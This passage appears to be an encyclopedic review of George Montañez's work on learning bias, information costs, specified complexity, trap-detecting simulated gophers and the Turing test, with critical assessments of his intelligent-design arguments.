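Montañez argues that the mathematical guarantees that seem to support Occam's razor depend on how few rules are considered, not on how simple they are. Occam's razor, a preference for simple rules, is often suggested as the right bias for machine learning. The guarantees seem to support it because they have this form: if a rule with a short description fits the training data, it will probably fit new data too. This works because there are few short descriptions, and a rule from a short list is unlikely to fit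 the data by luck. The guarantee would be just as good if a researcher wrote down a few very complicated rules before seeing the data and one of them fit. Cosma Shalizi, Montañez's supervisor, had made the same argument.

The thesis reviews experiments by Cullen Schaffer showing that a preference for simplicity can also do harm. Schaffer tested decision trees, which classify a case by asking a series of questions about it, with and without "pruning", which simplifies them. Pruning helped when the label depended on one attribute but hurt when it depended on whether an odd or even number of five attributes were true. Montañez concludes that simplicity is one bias among many, though often a sensible one when data are noisy or vary smoothly.

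The AMISTAD Lab has since studied how much bias a learner should have. In "The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search," Montañez and five students measured bias relative to a collection of possible datasets and calculated how much it raises the chance of success. According to Harvey Mudd College's summary of "The Bias-Expressivity Trade-off," a strongly biased algorithm favors certain outcomes whatever data it receives, which limits its ability to respond to new data.

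The trade-off exists because probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an algorithm gives the answer "all cats" a probability of 0.9 on average across the datasets it might see. That leaves an average of only 0.1 for the other 1,023 labelings of the ten photos combined. This algorithm will do very well if the photos are all cats, but it cannot do well across a wide range of other cases. More data will not fix that unless the algorithm gives the data more influence over its answer.

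A learner that is too flexible can overfit, memorizing its training examples, including their noise, without finding a pattern that carries over to new cases. To study this, the lab developed the labeling distribution matrix, a table of how an algorithm's outputs vary across training datasets. The lab uses it to estimate how much an algorithm can memorize. Any performance beyond that must come from generalization or luck.

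### Measuring difficulty in bits

Bill Zhu worked on the project "Information Costs of Tasks" as a member of the AMISTAD Lab. "Measuring Task Difficulty via Information Costs," which Montañez and Zhu presented in 2026, proposes a common scale in bits for comparing tasks from different fields. Harvey Mudd College mentions molecular biology, genetic algorithms and AI models as areas of application. Montañez had already used the term "information cost" in the thesis for I_Ω, the number of bits needed to find a target without help.

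One application is to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero used no records of human games, but its programmers did give it the rules, and Montañez and Zhu ask how much that knowledge helped. AlphaZero's output for chess covers 4,672 coded moves, of which only 20 are legal in the opening position. By a rough calculation, knowing the rules therefore gives the program an advantage of log2(4,672/20), or about 7.9 bits, over blind choice in finding a legal first move.

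The paper also applies the framework to information constraints in large language models. The thesis suggests that such a constraint would arise because an information resource cannot reveal more bits than it contains. For example, a 100-bit prompt cannot reliably pick out one of 2^200 equally likely answers unless the model learned the missing information in training.

Measurements on a scale like this depend on the choice of search space. If AlphaZero's programmers had listed only the legal moves, finding a legal move would have required zero bits, although chess would have been no easier. Comparing a chess program with a protein in bits therefore requires some principled way of choosing the space for each.

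*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), a paper on language models, instead defines a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The information a model contains about the task is the amount by which access to the model shortens that program. The two measures of difficulty can differ greatly. Blind guessing has a 1 in 2^1,000,000 chance of producing a string of one million zeros, so the task requires a million bits of information under the earlier definition, but a very short program can print the string.

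Neither measure includes computing time, so a task that requires few bits of information can still be very hard. For example, a large number completely determines its prime factors, so in Montañez's terms the dependence is total, but finding the factors can take an impractical amount of computation. Montañez set computational demands aside in the thesis.

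## Detecting intelligence and the link to the Walter Bradley Center

Montañez has also asked whether people can tell, from an object alone, that an intelligent agent made it. He has pursued this question in research papers and in interviews for the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, part of the Discovery Institute.

### The Bradley Center fellowship

Robert Marks, who worked with Montañez at Baylor, directs the Center and hosts its podcast. The Center also publishes Mind Matters, a website that covers AI "from a perspective that values the unique capabilities of human beings," according to its *About* page.

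In December 2020, Mind Matters' *How Toxic Bias Infiltrates Computer Code* described Marks and Montañez as "Bradley Center fellows." There seems to be no public account of what the fellowship involved, whether it was paid or whether it continues. His biography in Baylor University's 2025 lecture announcement, *Large Language Models, Model Collapse, and the Conservation of Information*, lists three other fellowships but not this one. He still writes for Mind Matters, which published his article on AI and the law, *Of Logic and Lawyers*, in February 2026.

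Marks interviewed Montañez for the podcast in October 2019. Montañez also spoke on panels at the COSM conference in 2019, in November 2022 and at least once more. Metacast's *The Limits and Possibilities of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates the podcast version of that later panel to May 30, 2024, but gives no date for the panel itself. It was probably at the 2023 conference, because Montañez discussed model collapse, in which AI systems degrade as they train on their own output, and that term came into use in 2023.

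Mind Matters often mixes Montañez's words with its editors' opinions. It summarizes *Computer Science Prof* (2024) as "Computers only compute," but the article quotes Montañez only on the party game behind the Turing test. In *Is the Turing Test Misguided?* (2020), the editors, not Montañez, call the test "a bit of a scam." In *How You Can Really Know You're Talking to a Computer*, they insert "hints" between his answers, including one that a thinking machine may be impossible, which he does not say in the interview.

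### From the Turing test to intelligent design

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with hidden partners and tries to tell the person from the machine. Montañez's *Detecting Intelligence*, a 2016 conference paper, treats the test as a chain from the sender to the words to the judge's verdict. The verdict cannot contain more information about the sender than the words do. If a coin flip decides whether the sender is a person or a machine, a judge needs one bit to be right every time. If the words carry only 0.2 bits, no judge can be reliable. The test therefore requires what the thesis calls dependence.

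The paper contains three arguments. One concludes that nature might contain signs of design:

- The Turing test relies only on the information in observable artifacts, such as words on a screen.
- Artifacts can reliably reveal an intelligent cause only if intelligent agents can do things that unintelligent systems cannot, and if physical objects can show the difference even when nobody knows their origin.
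- Nature contains physical objects of unknown origin.
- Natural objects may therefore carry reliable signs of an intelligent cause.

Another concludes that looking for such signs can be science:

- The Turing test is a reliable and scientifically legitimate way to detect intelligent agents.
- Developing tests of this kind can therefore be legitimate science.
- Intelligent design theory mainly aims to develop tests of this kind.
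- Its main aim might therefore be scientifically legitimate.

The last argument goes much further:

- Passing the Turing test indicates that there is probably an intelligent cause.
- To pass, a cause must produce artifacts that people repeatedly take for the work of an intelligent agent.
- People have repeatedly taken living things and the cosmos for the work of an intelligent agent.
- The cause of living things and the cosmos has therefore passed the test and is probably intelligent.

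Montañez presents the paper as a *reductio ad absurdum* of the Turing test, not as direct proof of a designer. Anyone who rejects its final conclusion has to give up the test. In the interview, which Mind Matters reissued as its *Bingecast*, he says the test and design detection "rise and fall together."

He also distinguishes two theories of intelligent design. The causal theory is that intelligent agents and unintelligent processes differ in what they can produce, and that observers can detect the difference. The historical theory is that nature shows signs that an intelligence acted in the past. He told Marks that the paper concerns only the causal theory. This is true of its two more cautious arguments, but its argument about living things and the cosmos has a historical conclusion.

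That argument fails because it relies on people's verdicts without evidence that they judge accurately. A judge who calls everything intelligent provides no information. In a Turing test, the organizers know which partner is the machine, so they can measure how often the judges are right. Judgments about nature can't be checked this way, because we have no set of universes already known to be designed or undesigned. Montañez notes that people have a strong tendency to see design in nature, but this is as much a reason to distrust their verdict as to accept it.

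### Objections to the comparison

One of several objections Montañez answers is that biologists already know how living things arose. He replies that engineers know how a computer works down to its transistors, so if a known mechanism ruled out intelligence, no computer could count as intelligent. He is right that having a mechanism does not rule out intelligence. But in the computer's case the question is whether the mechanism itself is intelligent, whereas evolution is a rival explanation for features that might otherwise suggest a designer.

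Another objection is that a judge can question a machine but not nature. Montañez replies that experiments put questions to nature, that organisms respond to new challenges, and that a one-way message such as a mayday call can reveal an intelligent sender, but he concedes that if questioning is essential, the equivalence becomes "a mere uncanny similarity." Questioning does matter in Turing's version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* stresses that the machine must survive repeated interrogation by someone who knows that one of the participants is a machine.

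A more basic objection is that Turing may have been setting a standard of performance rather than offering a way to infer a cause. He replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered meaningless, with a question about how well a machine plays a game. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that the test describes how people come to judge something intelligent, rather than testing intelligence itself. On that reading, the premise that the test reliably detects intelligence is false, and the argument does not apply to Turing.

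The Stanford Encyclopedia interprets Turing differently, as claiming that success in conversation gives "good grounds" for supposing that a machine is intelligent. Montañez's argument does apply to people who use the test that way. But even they already know that there is a sender and use the test only to judge what it is like, whereas design detection has to establish that there was a sender.

Shared assumptions also don't show that anything in biology was designed. Montañez is right in his more careful conclusion that people who accept the Turing test cannot rule out design detection before looking at the evidence. Archaeologists infer design from stone tools, and researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which Marks raised in the interview, look for it in radio signals. But both groups can compare what they find with what natural processes are known to produce, and intelligent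 design needs a method for doing the same with living things.

### The 2018 model of specified complexity

Its advocates most often propose using specified complexity, the property of being both improbable and matched to an independently given pattern. In *Specified Complexity Made Simple*, Dembski traces the term to the biologist Leslie Orgel and illustrates it with strings of letters. The word BOAT repeated ten times has a pattern but is simple, while random letters are complex but match no pattern. A meaningful sentence is complex and matches a pattern, and Dembski compares it to DNA that codes for a protein.

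In 2018, Montañez published "A Unified Model of Complex Specified Information" in *BIO-Complexity*. Its abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Um modelo matematizado unificado da Informação Complexa Especificada* (2018), says the model puts four earlier measures into a common mathematical form. Two are versions of specified complexity by Dembski and by Winston Ewert and colleagues. The others are Michael Behe's irreducible complexity and functional information, a measure by Robert Hazen and colleagues, who do not advocate intelligent design. The common form is

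SC(x) = −log2(r × p(x)/ν(x))

The terms are:

- p(x) is the probability of the outcome x under the chance process being tested.
- ν(x) measures how well x fits the pattern. A larger value means a better fit.
- r is a scaling factor at least as large as the sum of ν over all possible outcomes.

With r set this way, the chance process produces a score of b bits or more with probability at most 2^−b. This is because each outcome x with such a score has probability at most 2^−b × ν(x)/r, and the values of ν(x)/r sum to at most 1.

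Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times and the pattern is "many heads." In the functional-information version, ν is 1 divided by the share of all sequences with at least as many heads as the observed one. The scaling factor is then |X|(1 + ln|X|), where |X| = 2^20 is the number of possible sequences.

| Outcome | Assumed coin | Probability of that exact sequence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular sequence with 10 heads | Fair | 1 in 1,048,576 | −3.1 bits |
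| All heads | Fair | 1 in 1,048,576 | 16.1 bits |
| All heads | Lands heads 90% of the time | About 1 in 8 | −0.9 bits |

The first two sequences are equally improbable, so their scores differ only because of the pattern. The last row shows the model's main limitation. A high score is evidence against one particular chance process, and someone who has not considered a biased coin could mistake its results for design. To apply the model to a protein, a researcher needs the probability that evolution would produce it, and that probability is disputed.

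A commenter in *New Unified Model of Specified Complexity*, a thread on the forum Peaceful Science, saw little new in the paper and argued that unifying the measures makes them fragile, because all of them may share a flaw found in one. That goes too far, since a bad estimate of p can ruin one calculation without affecting another that uses a better estimate. But every version needs a defensible value of p.

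### Gophers and traps

The AMISTAD Lab applied the model to a simulated world in which the researchers knew the right probabilities. In *The Gopher's Gambit* (2021), Hom, Maina-Kilaas and colleagues asked whether artificial gophers would live longer if they could recognize traps built to kill them. The National Science Foundation partly funded the work, and the Center's website, Mind Matters, covered it in *Can a Robot Be Programmed To Detect a Trap?* (2021).

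Each trap is a grid of 12 cells containing a door, food and a path between them. Each of the other nine cells can hold any of 91 pieces, which are wires, laser guns or bare floor, so there are 91^9 (about 4.28 × 10^17) possible layouts. When a gopher enters, a pulse travels from the door along any properly connected wires and fires any gun it reaches. Random layouts killed the gopher only 1.9 percent of the time.

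The gophers judge a layout by its coherence, the number of properly matched connections per cell that holds a wire or gun. They calculate the 2018 score on the assumption that every layout is equally likely, and treat a trap as intentional if it scores at least 13.29 bits. By the bound above, at most one random layout in 10,000 should score that high. The paper's counts of layouts give these scores:

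| Connections / filled cells | Share of layouts at least this coherent | Score | Gopher's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 9 | 2.8% | −0.2 bits | Random |
| 5 / 9 | 0.0043% | 9.1 bits | Random |
| 4 / 7 | 0.00021% | 13.5 bits | Intentional |
| 10 / 9 | 3 layouts in total | 51.6 bits | Intentional |

The test flagged all 63 traps that people had designed and wrongly flagged 17 of 20 million random ones. The counts, which imply about 43 false alarms, are too high because the method counts some layouts with several connections more than once. This overcounting makes the gophers slower to suspect a trap, so it does not inflate the results.

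In the main experiment, each gopher faced up to 50 traps, about a fifth of them designed, and starved if it went too long without eating. The researchers ran 10,000 trials for each setting. Gophers without the test normally entered a trap with 80 percent probability, which rose as they got hungrier.

| Outcome | With the test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Survived all 50 traps | Just over 11% | 0.4% |
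| Killed by a laser | 43.6% | 72.7% |
| Starved | 45.3% | 26.9% |

Hom and colleagues also ruled out caution alone as the explanation for the gophers' advantage. They created a "cautious" gopher that rejected traps just as often but at random, and it did worse whenever the traps were a mix of random and designed.

The experiment shows that the model can work when its assumptions hold. In the experiment, traps come only from people or uniform chance, so evidence against chance is evidence for people. Biology has at least one more possible source, natural selection, which can also produce coherent structures. The test would flag a coherent trap whether a person or an evolutionary algorithm had made it.

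The lab took up part of this problem in a 2022 paper that used genetic algorithms to make traps. In Harvey Mudd College's *ICAART 2022 Highlights HMC CS Research* (2022), Montañez said the paper would "test and challenge" assumptions in the original study, including how closely coherence tracks function. Hom and colleagues cautioned that their result does not explain how the ability to perceive intentions would arise in nature. They argue that selection can preserve a useful trait, but that usefulness alone does not explain where it came from.

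### Chatbots and the Turing test

Montañez's other objection to the Turing test is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. He told Marks in 2019 that programmers were building systems to pass the test rather than to be generally intelligent. If a generally intelligent system "happened to pass," he said, the test would be a good measure.

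His main example was Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that fooled 33 percent of the judges in a 2014 competition. Its creators presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could blame its mistakes on age or poor English. Montañez said the chatbots of 2019 did not pass the test, since most adults knew they were not talking to a person.

Language models have since made that answer outdated. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes and then pick the person. They analyzed 1,023 games with undergraduates and paid online participants. They instructed some models to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as a check on the judges.

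| System | Persona | Judges who picked the AI as human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

The results partly support Montañez's objection. A persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model more intelligent, much as a persona helped Goostman. But OpenAI built GPT-4.5 as a general-purpose model, not to pass the Turing test, which is closer to the situation in which he said passing would mean something.

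The judges also made the test easier than it could have been by making small talk in 61 percent of games and probing knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Those who said something strange or tried to override the model's instructions were the most accurate. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), which criticizes an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, argues that even the best machine should not beat real people more than half the time. By that standard, a score of 73 percent means the judges could detect a difference but misread it, since reversing their verdicts would have made them right 73 percent of the time.

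### Understanding, general intelligence and risk

Montañez has consistently argued that AI systems depend on people and do not understand what they produce. At COSM in 2019, the futurist Ray Kurzweil said that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had needed no instructions to beat humans. According to Mind Matters, Montañez replied that "a human must define the incentive structure, also encoding the assumptions."

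In 2022, he and Marks debated Blake Lemoine, whom Google had fired after he claimed that its chatbot LaMDA might be sentient. According to COSM (2022), Montañez said that "adversarial questions" expose failures that show "that there is no understanding whatsoever." He also compared Lemoine's description of LaMDA as a child to the excuses people had made for a chatbot posing as an immigrant teenager. The article adds its own complaint that LaMDA repeats the ideology of programmers and celebrities.

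The argument from failures weakens as the failures become rarer, but Montañez now has a more theoretical argument. In lectures at Baylor in November 2025 and at Cambridge in February 2026, he argued against the view that large language models are "rational, information-generating entities." The question in the abstract of the University of Cambridge's *Large Language Models, Model Collapse, and the Conservation of Information* (2026) is whether these models can produce "endless coherent and correct text from finite training data."

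Model collapse is good evidence that a system can't improve indefinitely by recycling its own output, but much weaker evidence that models do not reason. Reasoning often works out what the available information already implies, and people do not create new evidence by thinking either. A model can also get information from outside its training text by running code or checking a proof.

Montañez has said little in public about general intelligence beyond his comments on the Turing test. *Of Logic and Lawyers* responds to the economist Gary Smith, who criticized a forecast by Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman that AI would match people at most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. *The Limits and Possibilities of Artificial Intelligence*, Mind Matters' summary of the later COSM panel, attributes the remarks about creativity to Marks and Dembski. A search found no statement by Montañez on existential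 risk from AI.

He has written about more immediate harms. In a Mind Matters article on AI ethics based on a Bible verse, he argues that developers should sometimes accept a less accurate model to protect privacy or avoid racial discrimination. He also co-wrote a 2019 paper with Mitchell Neubert on virtue as a guide to designing and using AI.

### Academic dissent

On his home page, Montañez calls driving dissenters out of academia "a terrible way to seek truth," arguing that it makes the resulting consensus less trustworthy. *Detecting Intelligence* ends similarly, with a sarcastic passage about the idea that most scientists could not be wrong on a well-studied issue.

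The point about trust follows from his work on dependence. Harvey Mudd College's *Publications* lists a 2020 paper by him and two students on the role of dependence in forming a consensus. Suppose ten experts each have a 70 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question that starts out evenly balanced. If they judge independently and all agree, the odds that they are right are almost 4,800 to 1. If nine of them repeat the first one's answer, the odds are only 7 to 3.

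Punishing dissent can therefore make agreement less informative. But this does not show that pressure produced the consensus on evolution, which also rests on separate lines of evidence from fossils, anatomy and genetics.
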